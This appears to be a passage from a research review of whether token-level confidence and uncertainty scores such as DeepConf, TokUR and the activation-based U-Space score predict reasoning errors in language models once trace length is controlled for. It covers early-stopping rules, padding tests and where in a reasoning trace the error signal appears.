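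At words such as "wait", confidence dropped to 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average and took about 50 tokens to recover. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces but occurred more often in incorrect ones, which had 7.7 of these words per thousand tokens on GSM8K, compared with 6.9 in correct traces. This partly supports the reasoning behind DeepConf, since hesitation lowers confidence and is associated with error. However, a 50-token dip nearly disappears when confidence is averaged over 2,048 tokens.

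Shorter windows could preserve such dips, and they helped on MATH500. A moving average that gives most weight to the last few hundred tokens had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.585 for DeepConf's window. On GSM8K no alternative beat the original setting. Fu and colleagues found that a longer window did better on harder problems, with average accuracy rising from 83.5% at 512 tokens to 84.4% at 2,048. Liu and colleagues, who used the same small model as Mallappa, report that the tail score often improved only up to a moderate number of tokens and then levelled off or got worse. The best window probably depends on how long the traces are.

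### Stopping early or sampling fewer traces

Sampling fewer traces is a much simpler way to save tokens than DeepConf's online mode. Mallappa compared the two by simulation on the finished traces. For each problem, four warm-up traces ran to the end and set the normal level of confidence. A stopping rule then applied to the other 12 traces and could end any of them after its first 128 tokens. A stopped trace counted towards token use but had no vote.

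One of the rules was DeepConf's. Another was CUSUM, a standard test for a sustained drop in a noisy signal. CUSUM keeps a running total S, which grows while confidence z stays below normal by more than a tolerance κ and never goes below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − zₜ − κ)

With κ at 0.5, two consecutive tokens one standard deviation below normal raise the total to 1.0, and one token a standard deviation above normal returns it to zero. The rule stops the trace when the total passes a limit, so long dips should trigger it but brief ones should not.

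Neither rule beat sampling fewer traces. On MATH500, with half the compute used for all 16 traces, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. With 70% of the compute, sampling fewer traces gave 90.8%, CUSUM 89.4% and DeepConf's window 88.7%. On GSM8K, these methods were within 0.6 points of each other between 40% and 70% of the compute. Cutting every trace at a fixed number of tokens did far worse on both benchmarks, because it removed long traces that would have reached the correct answer.

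A trace stopped early still uses the tokens generated before it stopped, unlike a trace that is never started. In DeepConf's results for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping traces early saved 30% of the tokens. If the strict setting stopped nine in ten of the later traces, as intended, and the traces were of similar length, the stopped ones had already run for about two-thirds of their full length.

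The simulation also put DeepConf at a disadvantage, because its four warm-up traces take up a quarter of the budget, while 16 out of 512 take up 3%. Mallappa notes that with only 200 and 300 problems, the experiment can't reliably detect differences of less than about one point.

On some harder problems, DeepConf achieved accuracy that the plain vote couldn't have matched by sampling fewer traces. For DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, the plain vote never got above 86.7% with any number of traces up to 512, while the strict online mode reached 92.5% with 22% of the tokens. On HMMT 2025, the plain vote's best was 69.6%, compared with 77.6% online. However, in eight of the 20 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, the strict mode failed to match the plain vote's accuracy with fewer tokens.

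### Would the result hold for larger models?

The audit does not show how DeepConf behaves in the setting it was built for. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the token totals imply an average trace of about 21,000 tokens, or ten windows. The audit's traces averaged 3,761 tokens on MATH500 and 2,081 on GSM8K. Slow drift has more opportunity to lower the minimum in a longer trace, so the length penalty could be larger in that setting. But a real breakdown also has more room to fill a whole window, so the score could carry more information too.

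In the audit's test of voting, accuracy on MATH500 also had little room to improve. The full vote was right on 92.0% of problems, and keeping only the best-scoring traces never raised that figure. Only 92.5% of the problems had a correct answer among their 16 traces, so a perfect filter could have gotten just one more of the 200 problems right. GSM8K is a fairer test because a perfect filter could have raised accuracy from 91.0% to 98.0%. Filtered votes there ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%, and no score consistently improved on the full vote.

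No one appears to have repeated the length-removed test on a larger model. The closest evidence is in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 512 traces per question from four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Across four mathematics competitions, average accuracy was 69.2% with the plain vote, 69.8% with weighting by average confidence, and 72.9% with DeepConf's tail score and a 10% filter. The tail score's advantage has therefore also appeared outside its designers' own experiments.

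Wang and colleagues propose a different score, which adds a bonus if confidence is higher in the last tenth of a trace than in the first. It reached 74.6%. To check for a length effect, they divided each question's traces into a shorter and a longer half and voted within each. Their score still outperformed the other methods in both halves. This is a weaker control than Mallappa's because traces within a half can still differ greatly in length. It also tests their own score, not the lowest window.

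Correct traces were generally shorter in their data as well, but for Gemma-3-27B on HMMT 2025 they were longer. That was also the only one of the 16 model and benchmark combinations where DeepConf's tail score did worse than the plain vote (13.3% compared with 20.0%). A hidden bias toward short traces would produce this pattern, although the difference is only two problems out of 30.

Other tests of DeepConf have been less favourable, but they don't isolate length either. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, plots DeepConf's confidence over the course of correct and incorrect traces for three AIME 2024 problems, and the curves overlap heavily. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best version of DeepConf, which used average confidence over the whole trace, completed 43.8% of a set of web-browsing tasks, compared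 with 43.2% for majority voting.

The missing comparison between filtering by confidence and filtering by length would need no new traces, because Fu and colleagues already generated 4,096 complete traces for every problem. Keeping only the shortest 10% of traces in each sample before the vote would show how much of DeepConf's gain could be achieved by selecting on token count alone.

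## Token-level scores tested at equal length

Comparing traces of about the same length is a more direct test of whether token-level scores contain information about errors beyond length. Filtering by length alone can't show this. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues ran this test on 13 scores, including trace length and a new score of their own. They also added filler to traces to see which scores changed.

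### Reading doubt from a model's activations

As a language model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the token's activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed the J-lens, a tool that links these numbers to words. For any word, it estimates which change to a layer's activations would most increase the model's tendency to write that word, immediately or later. Averaging this estimate over many ordinary texts gives one fixed direction per word.

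Braun and colleagues started with a published list of 61 doubt words, such as "unclear" and "contradictory", and another of 348 certainty words, such as "conclusive". They sorted both lists into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. In each category, they averaged the directions of the doubt words and subtracted the average direction of the certainty words, which removes whatever the two groups have in common. They then made the four resulting directions perpendicular to one another.

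Comparing a token's activations with these directions gives four values, positive for doubt and negative for certainty. The method rescales them so that their squares add up to 1, then combines the rescaled values a₁ to a₄ into one doubt reading:

A = √( Σₖ [log(1 + exp(2aₖ))]² )

The reading ranges from 0.63, when all four values are equally negative, to 2.63, when they are equally positive. A negative value in one category can't cancel a positive value in another. But the rescaling discards the overall strength of the four values, so faint doubt in every category counts as much as strong doubt.

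The final uncertainty score multiplies the doubt reading at the marker that ends the reasoning by H, the mean token entropy of the reasoning trace:

S = A × H

This method requires access to the model's activations, but not graded answers, training on the task or repeated sampling. For Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, it added less than a millisecond per question, while semantic entropy, which needs ten extra answers, added at least 55.6 seconds.

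Every token also has its own readings, so a developer can follow the kinds of doubt through an answer. In one example, the strongest category is missing information where Qwen3.5 writes that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed. It is conflicting evidence where the model writes that Hamlet loved Ophelia but treated her cruelly, and general uncertainty at the last word, "her", which is harder to explain. Braun and colleagues illustrate these readings with individual answers but don't test whether the readings can locate a mistake. The final score uses only the doubt reading at the end marker.

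### What remains at equal length

The researchers tested three open reasoning models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and Mistral's Magistral 1.1. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times per question. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA, Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). The researchers left out responses that hit the token limit or had no readable answer. These made up at most 7.4% of responses for any model on any benchmark.

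Wrong traces tended to be longer than right ones, so length alone predicted correctness well. To control for length, Braun and colleagues divided each model's responses on a benchmark into ten equal-sized groups by token count. They computed an AUROC within each group and averaged the ten results.

The table gives the standard AUROC followed by the AUROC at equal length, averaged over the four benchmarks. TokUR makes small random changes to the model's weights and adds up the resulting changes in token probabilities over the trace. Feature-Gaps compares the model's activations under instructions to be honest with its activations under instructions to be dishonest, and needs graded answers to fit the comparison. The DeepConf score here is the average confidence over all tokens, not the confidence of the least confident window.

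| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.701 → 0.521 | 0.677 → 0.527 | 0.678 → 0.523 |
| TokUR | 0.751 → 0.651 | 0.683 → 0.613 | 0.655 → 0.542 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.725 → 0.662 | 0.698 → 0.635 | 0.641 → 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.683 → 0.658 | 0.694 → 0.686 | 0.658 → 0.635 |
| DeepConf average | 0.703 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.691 | 0.609 → 0.636 |
| Mean token entropy (H) | 0.683 → 0.661 | 0.728 → 0.689 | 0.608 → 0.626 |
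| Doubt reading (A) | 0.731 → 0.663 | 0.715 → 0.667 | 0.685 → 0.676 |
| U-Space score (A × H) | 0.732 → 0.684 | 0.743 → 0.710 | 0.657 → 0.683 |

The AUROC of trace length falls almost to 0.5, so the groups remove most of the length signal. Several other scores stay well above chance, which shows that they contain information about errors beyond length. The U-Space score has the highest AUROC at equal length for all three models, but its lead over the best rival method is 0.047 for Magistral and only about 0.02 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

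Without the length control, TokUR does better than the U-Space score on Gemma 4, and token count predicts errors better than the U-Space score on Magistral (0.678 compared with 0.657). A developer who wants to catch as many errors as possible has no reason to ignore length when it helps predict them.

Controlling for length lowers the AUROC of the U-Space score by only 0.018 on average. The AUROC falls by 0.048 for Gemma 4 and 0.033 for Qwen3.5, but rises by 0.026 for Magistral. The rise probably comes from mean token entropy, whose AUROC also rises for that model. If Magistral's average entropy falls as its traces get longer, its long wrong traces look too certain next to short right ones. Comparing traces of equal length removes that error. Vashurin and colleagues found the same problem on arithmetic.

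The U-Space score measures more than the use of doubt words. Counting the distinct doubt words in a trace gave an AUROC of only 0.521 to 0.586 at equal length, depending on the model. About 77% of Gemma 4's traces contained no doubt words, and on those traces the U-Space score had an AUROC of 0.686, almost the same as on the full set.

Probes trained on graded answers can do considerably better, but only when the test questions come from the same benchmark as the training questions. In that case, a linear probe of the activations had equal-length AUROCs of 0.771 for Gemma 4, 0.756 for Qwen3.5 and 0.720 for Magistral. On other benchmarks these fell to 0.591, 0.616 and 0.635, below the U-Space score in every case. The U-Space score's main advantage is therefore that it works without labels from the task at hand.

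The length groups don't control for question difficulty. Two traces of 3,000 tokens may come from an easy question and a hard one, and a score can separate them by tracking difficulty. Mallappa's *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* used a stricter test that compared attempts at the same problem. After controlling for length, only a weak spectral signal remained, and DeepConf's lowest-window score fell to chance. The two results are compatible, because the tests also used different models and different versions of the DeepConf score.

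Some groups also contain few errors. Gemma 4 was right on 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so a group of 100 responses has about 11 wrong answers on average, and the groups with short traces probably have fewer. The AUROC for any one group is therefore imprecise. Averaging over groups, benchmarks and repeated runs makes the overall figure steadier, but the repeated runs use the same questions, so they don't measure how much the figure would change with new questions.

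### Adding filler to a fixed answer

Braun and colleagues tested how a score changes when the same trace becomes longer, which grouping traces by length can't show. They used 24 short factual questions and Gemma 4. They first had the model answer without reasoning, for example "white" for "What color is snow?" They then inserted a counting sequence, "1, 2, 3, …", where the reasoning would normally go, followed by the same answer.

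They repeated this at 100 lengths, from a few tokens to thousands. At every length they checked that the original answer was still the model's most probable continuation, so only the filler could explain a systematic change in a score.

The table shows how each uncertainty score responded. A fall in the score means the model looks more confident. The last column shows how much each score's standard AUROC changed in the earlier test at equal length, averaged over the three models.

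| Uncertainty score | Effect of filler | AUROC change at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (negative log) | Rises | Not reported |
| TokUR | Rises | −0.094 |
| Mean negative log-probability | Falls | −0.016 |
| Mean token entropy | Falls | −0.015 |
| Self-certainty | Falls | −0.044 |
| DeepConf average | Falls | −0.018 |
| Probability of the first token | Almost none | −0.008 |
| Doubt reading at the end marker | Small change, then level | −0.042 |

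Sequence probability and TokUR are sums, so they rise with every added token. The averages fall towards the filler's own value, which is low because each number in a counting sequence is easy to predict. Vashurin and colleagues found the same opposite trends in natural outputs, but differences in content between short and long answers can't explain the trends here.

The doubt reading changes a little at first and then levels off. The method takes this reading only at the end marker, so it doesn't average it over the filler. The filler can still affect the reading indirectly, because the activations at the end marker depend on all the preceding text.

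Braun and colleagues tracked only the doubt reading, not the full U-Space score. The full score multiplies the doubt reading by mean token entropy, which filler lowers. Suppose a 1,000-token trace has a mean entropy of 0.30 and a doubt reading of 1.8, for a score of 0.54. Adding 1,000 filler tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the mean to 0.155. If the doubt reading stays at 1.8, the score falls to 0.28, and the answer looks about half as uncertain. To keep the score at 0.54, the doubt reading would have to rise to about 3.5, but it can't exceed 2.63. The full score is therefore almost certainly sensitive to padding, even though the doubt reading is not.

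The full score would have been awkward to track in this experiment because its entropy factor covers only reasoning tokens. The starting trace has none, so there is no initial value to compare with. A better test of the full score would insert filler into real reasoning traces, including wrong ones, and measure how often padding raises a wrong answer's score above that of an unpadded right answer.

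A test at equal length can't replace a padding test. When Braun and colleagues compare traces of equal length, the AUROC of mean token entropy hardly changes, yet adding filler strongly changes the score itself. Traces within a length group have similar lengths, so a bias that depends on length can barely change their ranking, but it still affects comparisons between short and long answers.

The doubt reading shows the opposite pattern. Filler barely changes it, but its AUROC falls by 0.042 on average at equal length, more than twice the fall for mean token entropy. In natural traces, long reasoning often means that the question was hard or an attempt failed, and the model may still represent the resulting doubt at the end. If so, part of the reading's predictive power overlaps with length, even though extra tokens alone don't raise the reading.

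A score that resists padding isn't necessarily useful. The probability of the first token barely changes when filler is added, but its average AUROC was only 0.533 even without the length control.

The padding test used only one model and 24 easy questions, and a long count before "white" is unlike the padding in ordinary reasoning, where a model usually repeats conclusions, explains obvious steps or rechecks results. Some of that text is less predictable than counting, and unnecessary hedging could raise mean entropy instead of lowering it. Repeated checks might also change the doubt reading, because they mention doubt or certainty directly.

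Grouping answers by length helps evaluate confidence scores but doesn't correct their length bias. A deployed system has to rank answers of different lengths. To benefit from the equal-length results, its developer would need to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths or use regression to remove the length trend from the scores.

### Where in the trace the signal lies

The doubt reading comes from the end of the reasoning, where Liu and colleagues found windows of 64 confidence values most informative. AUROC generally rose towards the end on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, but the paper plots the curves without listing the values.

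The curves are uneven, perhaps because a short window can span two phases of reasoning. Neighbouring windows share half their tokens, so similar AUROCs at adjacent positions are not independent evidence.

Because every window is the same size, differences in AUROC between positions can't come from the amount of text, but they could come from which traces are included. Every trace has a last window, but only traces longer than 1,500 tokens have a window that far from the end. The researchers don't report whether they used the same traces at every position. If they didn't, the AUROCs near the end and far from it may describe different sets of problems.

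The last window probably also contains the final answer. If right and wrong answers tend to differ in form, for instance because wrong ones are more often awkward fractions, the confidence values there could reflect that form rather than the quality of the reasoning. Computing AUROC by position within groups of equally long traces would test for an effect of length, and leaving out the answer would test for an effect of its form.

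The end of the trace is more informative on some tasks than on others. On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reading, confidence values from a 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted correctness only modestly better than chance, no matter how much of the end the network received. Values from a 7-billion-parameter model predicted it much better. Liu and colleagues point out that a coherent trace can still end in the wrong option when the alternatives are plausible.

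Other evidence suggests that much of the signal appears early. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on how uncertainty changes over a trace. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. For each uncertainty measure, the classifiers used its average over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to its values, and a measure of how well that line fits.

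With full traces, the best AUROC was 0.807, reached by the smallest model, Qwen2.5, on GSM8K. With only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801. Results were less consistent on ProntoQA, where Qwen2.5 reached only 0.519 with full traces.

These results are more compatible with those of Liu and colleagues than they seem. A signal can be strongest near the end and still be present at the start, and Grünefeld and colleagues also found that AUROC rose as they included more of the trace. The first 300 tokens may also not be early, because ordinary models often solve a GSM8K problem in fewer than 300 tokens. In those cases, the "first 300 tokens" are the whole solution.

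An early signal may also reflect a hard question rather than an attempt that is going wrong. Each model gave only one answer per question, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. Stopping early and starting again helps only if the attempt is going wrong.

Length may also contribute to these AUROCs, since Grünefeld and colleagues report neither a length control nor a length-only baseline. The slope could indirectly measure length. If entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.2 over a trace, the slope is −0.004 per token when the trace has 100 tokens and −0.001 when it has 400. Correct traces generally had steeper declines in uncertainty, as expected if they were also shorter. Measuring the slope against the fraction of the trace completed would remove this effect.

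Mistakes can be hard to find from peaks in uncertainty, as an example from Grünefeld and colleagues shows. Qwen3 correctly calculated the probabilities of two events as 50% and 25%, but then gave their ratio, 200%, instead of their difference, 25%. When it chose the ratio, uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the largest peaks came at the opening and at the heading of the final answer, both in this trace and in a correct one for a similar question. They attribute those peaks to the way the text is divided into tokens, not to the reasoning. Flagging only the most uncertain point would have picked out one of those peaks and missed the mistake.
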